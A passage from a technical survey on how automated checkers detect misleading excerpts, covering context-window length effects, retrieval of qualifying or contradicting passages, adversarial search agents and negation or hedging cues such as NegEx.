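The wide context in that experiment was only an abstract, and abstracts can mislead too. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Except in the humanities and social sciences, articles tended to word the result more cautiously in the discussion than in the other two places. A window that covers the whole abstract may therefore miss the authors' reservations.

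Some systems do better with more context. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that starts with the abstract and retrieves passages from the full paper if the abstract does not settle the claim. It scored 86.7 out of 100, 4.5 points more than the best method that used only abstracts. On a test set of 91 claims, that gain amounts to about four claims. The checker accepts any definite verdict based on the abstract, so it never searches the full paper for a reservation that would overturn that verdict.

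The same study found that models differ in how they handle incomplete evidence. Given only abstracts, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error and reported support for 34% of the claims that the abstract left open. A threshold tuned for one model would probably not suit the other.

*PaperAsk* (2025) found a larger improvement when it tested chatbots on checking claims against papers. The chatbots failed 12% to 18% of the time when given links through their web interfaces, but 1% to 3% of the time when given the full text directly. The web versions tended to read the abstract and stop once they had enough for an answer, which led to errors when the key idea came later. But the two set-ups differed in more than the amount of text, so the wider context may not account for the whole improvement.

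Weaker models can do worse with the full text than with an abstract. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave models either the abstracts or the full texts of the studies behind medical reviews. Most of the worst-performing models were more accurate with abstracts alone, by as much as 24.8% for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. The best models usually gained from the full text, and DeepSeek R1 improved by 4.8%. In a detector, a wide window may therefore help with one checker and cause false alarms with another.

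### True statements about the wrong case

Some misleading excerpts state a fact about a different year, place or person from the one in the claim. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such statements, using 959 multiple-choice questions that each included an "insufficient information" option. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, and an accurate sentence about 2016 would point to the wrong answer.

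The researchers tested six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without context, so that they could attribute wrong answers to the added text. The table shows how often, on average, the six models switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

| Statement | Alone (%) | With the correct statement added (%) |
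|---|---|---|
| True, but about another case | 29.3 | 0.9 |
| False, about the right case | 75.4 | 21.0 |

OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the 29.3% average. It changed its answer on 72.8% of its questions, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Adding the correct statement nearly removed the effect of the true but irrelevant one, which is good evidence that a wider context can fix a wrong verdict.

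The added statement was ideal, though, because it answered the question directly and the prompt contained only one other statement. In the drug trial example, the sentence about age gives a reason to doubt the first answer about whether the drug works, but it doesn't give a different answer. In a real report, it would also be surrounded by many other sentences.

The false statements matter here because an excerpt can also directly contradict the rest of its source. An article might quote a manufacturer's claim about its drug and report a contrary finding further down, so a checker that goes through the article in order would read the claim first. In the experiment, false statements misled the models in 38.1% of cases when they came before the correct statement, but in 3.9% when they came after it. The question preceded both statements in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the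 first statement had more influence because it came first or because it was closer to the question.

When asked separately whether a true statement about another case applied to the question, the models recognised that it didn't only 62.4% of the time. Even on the questions where they had recognised this, the statement alone led them to the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain roughly halved the errors caused by true statements about another case, but it also lowered their accuracy with just the correct statement from 98.7% to 91.3%. A detector with similar instructions might catch more misleading excerpts but also reject some fair ones.

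The tests used single statements that named their date, place or subject, and the models chose an answer without reasoning first. Long documents could be harder because their scope is often implicit. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, may do better.

### How length affects the verdict

Adding text can lower a model's accuracy even when the text adds no relevant information. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) gave models true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian if Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. They then surrounded the facts with padding. When the input reached 3,000 tokens, average accuracy across five models had fallen from 92% to 68%. Accuracy also fell when the padding only repeated the relevant paragraphs, so distraction by irrelevant material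 was not the only cause.

As the inputs grew, the models also became more inclined to answer "false". Given more context, a checker with this bias would wrongly withdraw "supports" verdicts from fair excerpts. It might even report contradictions, in which case a change from "supports" to "contradicts" would be weaker evidence of a misleading excerpt than it seems. The experiment doesn't show whether this would happen, because the models had only two possible answers and may also have answered "false" when they couldn't tell.

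Even blank space can make a model's answer worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, asked a model for the value of x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. It correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, it restated the conditions correctly but concluded that it could not determine the answer. A detector making the equivalent error would change its verdict on a fair excerpt from "supports" to "settles nothing".

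The effect varied greatly between models and tasks. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 percentage point and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the same set of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemini gained 6.2 points on school mathematics problems. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures can't be used to predict how a current checker will behave. Because the effect varies so much, it is worth measuring for whichever checker a system uses.

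Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on fact-checking itself in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*. Five open-weight models judged whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. The researchers put the evidence at 11 positions inside unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas and varied the total length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The table shows accuracy for three of the models on FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia content. Guessing would give about 50%. Each range gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four lengths.

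| Model | No evidence (%) | Evidence without padding (%) | Evidence at the start (%) | Evidence in the middle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 82 | 69–75 | 52–63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62 | 82 | 83–84 | 71–83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 80–84 | 76–83 |

When the evidence was in the middle of a padded prompt, the smallest of these models was at most 63% accurate, about the same as with no evidence, and at 16,384 tokens its accuracy was close to chance. The two larger models lost much less accuracy. Accuracy did not always fall steadily as the prompt got longer. Qwen3-32B did worst at 4,096 tokens and had recovered by 16,384.

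A detector that adds equal amounts of text on both sides of an excerpt puts the excerpt in the middle of the window, where these models tended to do worst. Repeating the excerpt after the window, just before the claim, might reduce false alarms, but it would also draw attention to the excerpt while leaving any qualifier in the middle.

Du and colleagues suggest having the model copy out the relevant evidence before it answers, which improved GPT-4o's results on a long-text benchmark by up to 4%. To detect a misleading excerpt, the model would also have to copy the qualifier that the excerpt left out. If it copied only the sentences that resemble the claim, it would effectively repeat the excerpt-only check.

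Many smaller NLI models accept only about 512 tokens, so a wider context may not fit. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests whether models can verify claims about research papers, this limit cut off most of the evidence retrieved for the NLI checkers. In a detector, the result would depend on where the text is cut. If the cut removes the text after the excerpt, it may also remove the qualifier, and the excerpt passes. If the window begins with 600 tokens of earlier text, the checker never reaches the excerpt, so support disappears even when the excerpt is fair.

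Wadden and colleagues measured the effect of limiting input length by replacing their long-text model with one that stops at 512 tokens. On SciFact, where 27% of the inputs were longer than that, F1 fell from 72.5 to 67.6. On two other datasets, where fewer than 15% were longer, the short-text model did slightly better, so reading more text helped only where the limit would have cut off a larger share of inputs.

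A model can also give the wrong verdict when it has all the evidence it needs. In one test reported in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the system worked from a selected set of evidence and made 62 errors. In 56 of these, the model giving the verdict had the complete reference evidence, so a wider context would not have supplied anything missing.

### More text and stricter verdicts

Giving a checker more of the source can also make it too strict. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, collected 250 statements from journal articles, each with a reference cited for it. Experts judged that the reference fully supported 124 statements, partly supported 14, and did not support 112. The researchers then gave three GPT models different amounts of the cited work and asked for the same judgement. The table shows the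 accuracy of two of the models. In the last row, OpenAI's software searched the attached paper for relevant text.

| Text from the cited work | GPT-4 Turbo, all statements (%) | GPT-4o, all statements (%) | GPT-4o, fully supported statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 58.8 | 56.0 | 29.8 |
| Title and abstract | 61.6 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Title, abstract and three passages | 70.0 | 58.8 | 34.7 |
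| Title and attached paper | 67.6 | 68.0 | 58.9 |

With the abstract, GPT-4o recognised only 17 of the 124 fully supported statements, fewer than it had with just the title. The models with low scores on these statements usually classified them as partly supported, sometimes for trivial reasons. One statement mentioned copper as an example of a metal catalyst, and GPT-4 Turbo marked it down because the cited article on the reaction did not name copper. In other cases, a sentence cited the reference for only one of its several claims, but the model checked the reference against all of them.

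These models are old, but a newer checker could be strict in the same way. The effect on a detector depends on how it treats partial support. When Zhang and Abernethy counted partial and full support as one category, more text generally improved the results. A detector that treats any drop from full support as a warning would have flagged most of the sound references that GPT-4o judged from the abstract. But ignoring partial support would make it miss qualifiers that limit a claim without overturning it. Asking the checker which part of a claim the source fails to support would help to distinguish a serious qualifier from a minor omission, such as the missing mention of copper.

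Another approach is to start with a longer excerpt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four language models answer questions about long documents and cite their evidence. The models always saw the whole document, but the researchers divided it into citable blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. They compared answers that cited similar total amounts of text, and scored whether the cited blocks were relevant and whether together they supported the statement citing them.

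Blocks of four or eight sentences scored best in 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. Single sentences did badly. When Llama-3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, it scored 0.37 with one-sentence blocks and 0.67 with eight-sentence blocks. The scoring method explains part of this difference, because it counts a long block as relevant if any part of it is. But the score for whether the blocks jointly supported the statement didn't have this bias, and it usually fell at the largest block size.

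The study measured how well models choose citations, so it does not show that a window of four to eight sentences gives the most accurate verdict. It does suggest that a system should let its models cite short paragraphs instead of requiring single sentences. The researchers had a similar impression when they checked 200 statements themselves. With blocks of one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond the citation to judge the claim, and with blocks of 16 or more, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

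### Separating length from content

Suppose a detector flags an excerpt when its support score falls by at least 0.4 in a wider context. A fair excerpt scores 0.92 alone but 0.47 in a long window, because the checker handles long inputs badly. The detector wrongly flags it for the 0.45 drop. Raising the threshold would prevent this error but let through some misleading excerpts.

The padding test mentioned earlier, which surrounds the excerpt with unrelated text of equal length, could also measure how much of a drop comes from length. This control is a proposal. Bernardelle and colleagues placed evidence in unrelated text, but did not compare the result with that for the same evidence in its original context.

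The padded run uses the same claim and keeps the excerpt in the same position as in the real window. If its support score is $p_k$, padding lowers the score by $s_0 - p_k$, and the real window lowers it by $s_0 - s_k$.

The difference between the two drops is

$$(s_0 - s_k) - (s_0 - p_k) = p_k - s_k.$$

This is the part of the drop that is not due to length. The excerpt-only score cancels out, so it is needed only to show that the excerpt alone seemed to support the claim. The table applies the control to two excerpts with invented scores.

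| Excerpt | Alone | Padded | Real window | Total drop | Drop not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Misleading | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the total drop flags both excerpts, but the last column flags only the misleading one.

The choice of padding would affect the result. In most of the models that Levy and colleagues tested, passages from unrelated books lowered accuracy more than passages resembling the relevant ones. If the checker handles book text less well than the real source, the control will overstate how much of the drop is due to length, and some misleading excerpts will go undetected. Padding from a similar document would be a closer match, but its content could affect the verdict. For example, a passage from a trial of another drug might report that the drug failed. The designer can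 test for this by giving the checker the claim and the padding without the excerpt. The correct verdict is then "settles nothing", and the designer should replace any padding that produces a different one.

One piece of padding may also have an unusual effect by chance, so averaging over several would be better. Doing this for every excerpt would take a lot of computation. A faster method would measure the average effect of padding at each window length once, on a sample of fair excerpts, and set a separate threshold for each length. This would correct for the checker's general weakness with long inputs, but not for excerpts that are unusually sensitive to padding.

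The control does not help if the checker fails completely at a given length. If padding alone lowers support from 0.92 to 0.10, the real window can lower it by at most another 0.10, and fair and misleading excerpts will look almost the same. The designer would then need a shorter window or a better checker.

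## How can a detector search the source for what qualifies or contradicts the claim?

A window around the excerpt can include a distant qualifier only if it also includes everything in between. That could be forty pages, and many checkers handle that much text badly. A search can instead keep the checker's input small by picking a few short passages from anywhere in the source, but it may miss the one that qualifies or contradicts the claim.

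### From the claim to a judgement

In the drug trial example, the excerpt is "Patients given the drug recovered four days sooner" and the claim is that the drug speeds recovery. A detector could search the source for qualifiers as follows.

1. Write several queries: the claim, its denial ("the drug does not speed recovery"), and the exceptions most likely to undermine it. When a claim rests on a comparison of two groups of patients, one likely exception is that the groups already differed in age or health. A language model can write these queries from the claim and the excerpt.
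2. Divide the source into passages of a few sentences, rank them separately for each query, and take the best few from each ranking.
3. Join each retrieved passage $q_j$ to the excerpt $e$, adding the heading above the passage so that the checker can tell what it refers to.
4. Run the checker on the claim with the excerpt alone, which gives a probability of support $s(e)$, and then with each joined text, which gives $s(e+q_j)$. Flag the excerpt if the largest drop, $\max_j\,[s(e)-s(e+q_j)]$, reaches a threshold.

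The last step is to compare a narrow and a wide context as before, but with retrieved passages instead of neighbouring ones. Sometimes two passages undermine the claim only together. For example, the patients' ages might appear in one passage, and a statement that older patients recover slowly from this illness might appear in another. Repeating the comparison with all the retrieved passages together would cover such cases.

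### Why the checker needs the excerpt as well

A simpler detector would skip the third step and check only whether any passage contradicts the claim. It would miss the problem if the researchers never matched the groups for age and the only sign of this was a line in the appendix: "The average age was 41 in the treated group and 58 in the other."

This line doesn't contradict the claim, because a drug can speed recovery whatever the patients' ages, and it doesn't contradict the excerpt either. But anyone who reads the line and the excerpt together will suspect that the treated patients recovered sooner because they were younger. The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

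| Text given to the checker | Support | Settles nothing | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Line about ages | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Excerpt and line about ages | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The probability of contradiction never rises above 0.09, so a detector that looks for contradictions would not flag the excerpt. But support falls by 0.51, which exceeds the flagging threshold of 0.4 used earlier.

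The choice of queries matters because most search programs rank passages by how similar they are to the query, and the line about ages mentions neither the drug nor recovery.

| Query | Passage it would probably retrieve |
|---|---|
| The drug speeds recovery | "Earlier studies suggested that the drug speeds recovery." |
| The drug does not speed recovery | The same sentence, since the queries differ by only a few words |
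| The treated and untreated patients differed in age or health | "The average age was 41 in the treated group and 58 in the other." |

Only the third query finds the qualifier, and whoever wrote it had to guess what kind of exception to look for. A fixed list of common weaknesses for each type of document could help. For medical trials, the list might include differences between the groups, patients who dropped out, and results that hold for only some patients.

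### What similarity search overlooks

Search programs often represent each text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. *SparseCL* (2024) explains that this measure cannot represent contradiction because two texts that both resemble a third will also resemble each other, while two texts that both contradict a third need not contradict each other. For example, "Anna took ten days to recover" and "Ben took three weeks" both contradict "Every patient recovered within a week", but they can both be true.

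*SparseCL* trains its embeddings for this task and ranks passages by their similarity to the query and by whether the difference between the two embeddings is concentrated in a few dimensions. This suits statements that differ on only one point, such as two reports of different recovery times for the same patients. It would probably not help find the line about ages, which has almost nothing in common with the claim.

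A detector can also filter the search results for sentences that contain negative expressions. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to find research abstracts that support or contradict a biomedical claim, using 188 examples from SciFact, 64 of which involved a contradiction. Some used embeddings, and others used BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The filter kept only sentences containing one of 23 negative expressions, such as "no evidence of", and an NLI model then judged each one.

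The table shows each version's mean reciprocal rank for contradictions. A search scores 1 if the first correct result is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

| Search method | Negation filter | Score for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 negated queries, with embeddings | No | 0.023 |
| Shared words | No | 0.109 |
| Shared words and embeddings | No | 0.385 |
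| Shared words, with a deeper search | Yes | 0.750 |
| Embeddings, with a deeper search | Yes | 0.766 |

The failure of the negated queries in Sahoo and colleagues' tests is weak evidence against writing queries for the denial of a claim. The version with negated queries also used a different scoring formula, which the researchers suspect of suppressing relevant contradictions. They attribute the failure to embeddings, which they say barely distinguish a statement from its denial. Their results suggest a different cause, since embeddings did slightly better than shared words once both had the filter, and shared words did badly without it.

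The filter would also discard the many qualifiers that contain no negative expression, such as the line about ages or "The difference vanished once we matched the groups for age." Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their system misses partial support and effects that hold for only some patients, because it sorts evidence only into support and contradiction.

The system did much worse in the public evaluation TREC BioGen 2025, which required searching 30 million abstracts. An automatic judge gave it an F1 score of 8.57 out of 100 for contradictions, which placed it second among the teams, behind a best run of 15.67. Several runs scored above 60 for supporting evidence. When human assessors checked eight runs by a strict standard, the best found 10% of the contradictions, and three found none. Searching a single source should be easier because it contains far fewer passages, but these results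 show that opposing evidence is much harder to find than supporting evidence.

### Testing every sentence

A detector could avoid retrieval errors by comparing every sentence of the source with the claim. In a preliminary test by Sahoo and colleagues, judging abstracts one sentence at a time was 4.8 times as effective at detecting contradictions as judging them whole.

The difficulty is that false alarms accumulate. If the checker wrongly reports a contradiction for a share $f$ of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ sentences is

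$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Sentences tested | Chance of a false alarm if $f$ = 1% | Chance if $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 45% |

A checker that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a hundred would flag almost every fair excerpt from a source of 600 sentences. To flag only 5% of fair excerpts, it would have to be wrong about no more than about one harmless sentence in 12,000. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, one confusing term may cause several errors in the same document, so the false-alarm rates would be somewhat lower.

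Retrieving only 15 passages gives the checker fewer chances to make a mistake. But those passages are closely related to the claim, so the checker will probably misjudge them more often than sentences about the trial's funding, for example. The designer should measure the error rate on retrieved passages, because a random sample of sentences would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

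*eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares every sentence in an answer with every sentence in its source documents. It classifies each source sentence as supporting the answer sentence, contradicting it, or being irrelevant to it. The 395-million-parameter model processes the whole answer and all the source text in one run, so its classification of each pair can take account of the surrounding sentences.

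For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same data to judge each pair in isolation. Its F1 score for contradictions was 70.04, against 89.20 for the model given all the sentences together. This is good evidence that sentences are easier to judge alongside the others. The main difficulty was rejecting irrelevant sentences. The best results came from penalising errors on irrelevant sentences ten times as heavily as errors on supporting or contradicting ones, even though irrelevant sentences were already by far the most common.

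Large language models erred in the other direction. When GPT-4o received the full answer and source text without solved examples, 91% of the contradictions it reported were real, but it found only 49% of those present. Asking a model to list every contradiction in one reading may therefore produce few false alarms but miss a large share of the contradictions.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a detector finds qualifiers. The annotators found only 94 contradicting pairs in the original material, compared with 4,565 supporting ones, so the researchers had people write more contradictions, which make up about 97% of those in the dataset. The writers put these contradictions in separate documents and made them incompatible with the answer, whereas the line about ages is compatible with everything else in the trial report.

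Chu and colleagues also tested whether showing contradicting sentences helps readers. In an experiment with 30 people, participants identified 27.9% of contradictions when the system pointed them to whole documents, 51.9% when it marked both supporting and contradicting sentences, and 23.4% when it marked only supporting sentences. The sample is too small to show that supporting sentences made people less careful, but they clearly did not help the way the contradicting ones did.

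### Searching for both sides

*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of searching within a single source. It defines a "quotation error" as a statement in one paper that misrepresents another paper it cites. The citing statement corresponds to the claim and the cited paper to the source, but there is no excerpt.

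Huang and colleagues used two datasets. From SciFact, they took 1,182 claims, each labeled from the cited paper's abstract. The second, NealSmith, consists of 250 citations from prominent science journals, which people had checked against the full papers. They kept the 222 that had a label and an available full text. The original labels were "fully substantiated", "partially substantiated", "unsubstantiated" and "impossible to substantiate", and they merged the middle two into a "contradict" category.

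In the three-query method, a language model wrote two hypothetical findings, one that would support the claim and one that would refute it. The system then searched the paper three times, once with the claim and once with each hypothetical finding, and passed six passages to Qwen-Plus, a language model from Alibaba, for a verdict. Unlike a bare denial of the claim, the refuting finding can describe an unfavourable result in the sort of language a paper would use.

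The table shows how Qwen-Plus performed on NealSmith with different parts of the cited paper. The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Text from the cited paper | F1, support | F1, contradict | F1, impossible to substantiate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 76.89 | 15.64 | 15.22 | 35.91 |
| Abstract and the ten sentences most like it | 80.08 | 19.33 | 14.83 | 38.08 |
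| Ten sentences most like the claim | 78.94 | 19.58 | 13.79 | 38.14 |
| Complete paper | 82.59 | 10.91 | 11.67 | 35.06 |
| Passages found by shared words and embeddings | 77.51 | 16.65 | 31.23 | 41.80 |
| Passages found by the three queries | 76.92 | 24.28 | 28.74 | 43.32 |

Qwen-Plus scored highest on supported citations when it was given the complete paper, but lowest on contradicted citations and those that were impossible to substantiate. The three-query search had the highest macro-F1. Most of its advantage over the ten selected sentences came from citations that were impossible to substantiate, where its F1 was about 14 points higher, compared with about 5 points higher for contradicted citations.

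The comparison with the other search method is more informative about the refuting query. The two methods scored almost the same on supported citations, but the three queries did 7.6 points better on contradicted ones. That difference would be expected if the refuting hypothesis helped to find opposing passages, but it is weak evidence. According to Huang and colleagues, the original study found errors in 25% of its citations, which suggests that the "contradict" category contained a few dozen at most, so a handful of verdicts could account for the difference. The paper also concludes that retrieval did not significantly improve on the other prompting methods.

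The best of these scores for contradicted citations is only 24.28. The merged labels may be partly responsible. Citations with minor inaccuracies are labeled as contradicted in this dataset, although a careful reader might say that the paper mostly supports them. Huang and colleagues name the merging and the small sample as limitations. A detector for misleading excerpts would also need a rule for whether a qualifier that limits a claim without overturning it counts as a contradiction.

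On SciFact, the three-query search scored 65.37, below the 70.92 for an abstract with ten extra sentences. But the people who labelled SciFact used only the abstracts, so a passage from deeper in the paper could not bring the model closer to their labels, and a correct verdict based on one could count as an error.

Training helped more than searching. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on labelled citations had a macro-F1 of 50.66 on NealSmith when given the abstract and ten sentences, but it scored 23.74 on contradicted citations, no better than the three-query search without training. The best result in the paper came from SciBERT, a much smaller and older model trained on scientific text, which scored 53.20 overall and 29.41 on contradicted citations. None of the trained models received passages from the three-query search, so it is unknown whether combining the two methods would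 improve the scores further.

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, applied the two-sided idea to much larger collections. A language model negates each claim, and the system searches Wikipedia, PubMed or Google with both the original and the negation. They report that accuracy typically rose by 2% to 10% in relative terms. In their tables, adding the negated claim raised accuracy in 44 of 60 combinations of dataset, model and collection and lowered it in 15. With Google, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 cases, though the median change was only about 1.5 percentage points.

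Opposing queries may work better than they did with this method, because some of its negated claims don't contradict the originals. One example in the paper changes "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" to "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. Another changes "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" to "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", and both could easily be true. A checker could catch these mistakes before the search by testing whether the negated claim contradicts the original.

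The system also ranks everything it finds by similarity to the original claim and keeps only the top sentences. This can discard a qualifier that the negated query retrieved, because the qualifier doesn't resemble the claim. Reserving some places for each query's results would prevent this. To show that the negation itself helps, an experiment should also compare the negated query with one that only rewords the claim, since any additional query may find something useful.

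### A second agent that looks for opposing quotations

Unlike a fixed set of queries, a language model that searches as an agent chooses each step based on the results of the last. If it found "see Appendix C for patient characteristics", it could then read that appendix.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) proposed an adversarial agent for GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation. The agent would select evidence against the claim and use additional quotations to expose misleading ones. They warned that exact quotations can still be cherry-picked. For example, citing a study may seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. They did not test the agent. The nearest equivalent is the debates that Khan and colleagues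 ran two years later, in which judges erred less often than in consultancies.

Menick and colleagues also discuss claims that no short quotation can support, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". They suggest accepting such a claim if an adversary fails to find evidence against it. The claim that an excerpt is fair has the same form, since it is true only if nothing in the source changes the excerpt's apparent meaning.

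How much an adversary's failure proves depends on how good it is at searching. Let $p$ be the probability that an excerpt is misleading before the search, $r$ the recall of the search, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose that one excerpt in ten is misleading and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the search catches 90% of misleading excerpts, finding nothing lowers the probability that an excerpt is misleading from 10% to 1.2%. If it catches only half, the probability falls to 5.5%, and if it catches one in ten, the probability barely falls, to 9.5%.

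An agent rewarded for finding objections may also produce bad ones. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* has a Challenger that looks for "counterevidence, missing qualifiers and context errors". It doesn't see the case made by its counterpart, the Advocate. Under its instructions, it must not invent an opposing position or change the claim's quantifiers, and it may report that the evidence supports the claim. If the claim is that the drug helps some patients, the Challenger must not read "some" as "all" and then object that one patient did not improve.

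*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a more detailed prompt to extract findings that contradict or qualify a claim. The model first has to identify every limitation the claim already states, so that it doesn't report them as objections. It then rates each finding from 1 (tangential) to 5 (directly contradicts the central assertion), with 4 for an unstated "hard limit or condition" on that assertion. The prompt includes a warning that many documents contain no such findings for a carefully worded claim, and that an empty list is often correct.

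A detector could use these ratings to control false alarms, for example by ignoring anything rated below 3. The prompt would need to include the excerpt, because only the excerpt shows that the claim depends on comparing the two groups. Without it, a model might reasonably rate the line about ages as tangential to the claim that the drug speeds recovery.

### When the source contains no counter-evidence

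Even a perfect search will fail if nobody has written anything that qualifies or contradicts the claim. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) studied how fact-checkers at PolitiFact and Snopes had handled 100 false or misleading claims. After excluding 25 that involved manipulated images, scam websites and other material unsuited to checking against text, they found that the fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the remaining 75 with evidence that made the claim impossible.

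For 49 of the 75 claims, the fact-checkers needed to know what the claim was based on. One such claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No credible source had written that vaccine production would not kill the sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

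These proportions come from claims that English-language fact-checkers chose to investigate, so they don't indicate how often the counter-evidence to a misleading excerpt is missing. But the study shows that a search for contradictions can miss a false claim. Another claim, that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022, was based on tax legislation that neither supported nor specifically refuted it.

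The fact-checkers had to establish that the claim came from that legislation before they could use it. A detector for misleading excerpts already knows which document the excerpt comes from, so it can reject the claim as soon as it finds that the document doesn't support it, even if nothing in the document contradicts it. For the exam option about the right to property, a search for contradictions would find nothing, because the page neither asserts nor denies it. The queries should therefore also cover how the source presents the excerpt's words, for example as a quotation, a hypothesis or an exercise.

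In other cases, the source supports the claim, but the claim has a problem that the source doesn't reveal. Glockner and colleagues describe a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco were illiterate, which fact-checkers rejected because it relied on a ten-year-old document. If that document gave the figure as current, an excerpt would represent it fairly, and searching the rest of the document would not show that the figure was out of date.

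## Which words around an excerpt warn that it may mislead?

The words that change an excerpt's meaning are sometimes in the same sentence, so there is no need to search the whole source. Suppose a court judgment contains the sentence "The appellant argues that the contract was void." (An appellant is someone who asks a higher court to overturn a decision.) The first four words show that this is one side's argument, but an excerpt that begins at "the contract" omits them. A program can look for such cues by checking the sentence against a fixed list, without using a language model or judging the claim.

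### Four families of cue

The table shows how an excerpt can lose a cue from each family, with two examples for the last. The sentences are invented.

| Family | Source | Excerpt | Similar cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The appellant argues that the contract was void. | "the contract was void" | "critics claim", "according to" |
| Negation | There is no evidence that the bridge was unsafe. | "the bridge was unsafe" | "not", "without" |
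| Condition or question | The inquiry will ask whether the minister knew of the payments. | "the minister knew of the payments" | "if", "unless" |
| Reversal or hedging | Sales rose in March. However, customers later cancelled most of the orders. | "Sales rose in March" | "but", "although" |
| Reversal or hedging | It may be that the fire started in the kitchen. | "the fire started in the kitchen" | "possibly", "early results suggest" |

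When an excerpt leaves out a cue such as "there is no evidence that", the remaining claim may still be true. "There is no evidence that the bridge was unsafe" would be true even if nobody had ever inspected the bridge, so it does not contradict the claim that the bridge was unsafe. The cue is therefore a reason to stop counting the passage as support for the claim, but not to report a contradiction.

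The detector only needs to look for cues outside the excerpt. If someone copies the whole sentence "The fire may have started in the kitchen", the word "may" is still there for the checker to read.

The position of a cue also matters. Cues of attribution, negation and condition usually come before the words they affect, in the same sentence, while reversal words often come in the next sentence. A "however" just before an excerpt is usually harmless, because it tends to introduce the point the author wants to make. In the sales example, "customers later cancelled most of the orders" would be a fair excerpt.

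### Why scope is harder than finding the cue

The *scope* of a cue is the set of words it governs. Medical researchers had to work out the scope of negations early, because a search of hospital records for "pneumonia" also returns patients whose records say "no pneumonia". Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, point out that "This is not an infection" rules out an infection, but "This is not the source of the infection" implies that there is one. Grammar alone doesn't show whether a negation rules out an infection. "We did not detect an infection" and "We did not treat the infection" have almost the same structure, but only the second implies that the patient was infected.

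Their program, NegEx, uses a list of 35 phrases. Some of these, such as "not ruled out" and "gram negative" (a type of bacteria), only look like negations, and NegEx ignores them. For the others, it marks a disease or symptom as absent if no more than five words separate it from the phrase. The researchers compared NegEx with an older program that used six phrases and marked everything from the phrase to the end of the sentence as absent.

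Half of their 1,000 test sentences contained a negation phrase or something resembling one. Those 500 sentences mentioned 604 diseases and symptoms, of which physicians judged 324 absent. The table shows the results for these sentences. Its first row is calculated from those counts, for a program that finds the cue but doesn't try to determine its scope.

| What the program marks as absent | Absent conditions found (%) | Marks that were right (%) |
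|---|---|---|
| Everything in the sentence | 100 | 54 |
| Everything after the phrase (older program) | 88 | 68 |
| Conditions within five words of the phrase (NegEx) | 82 | 84 |

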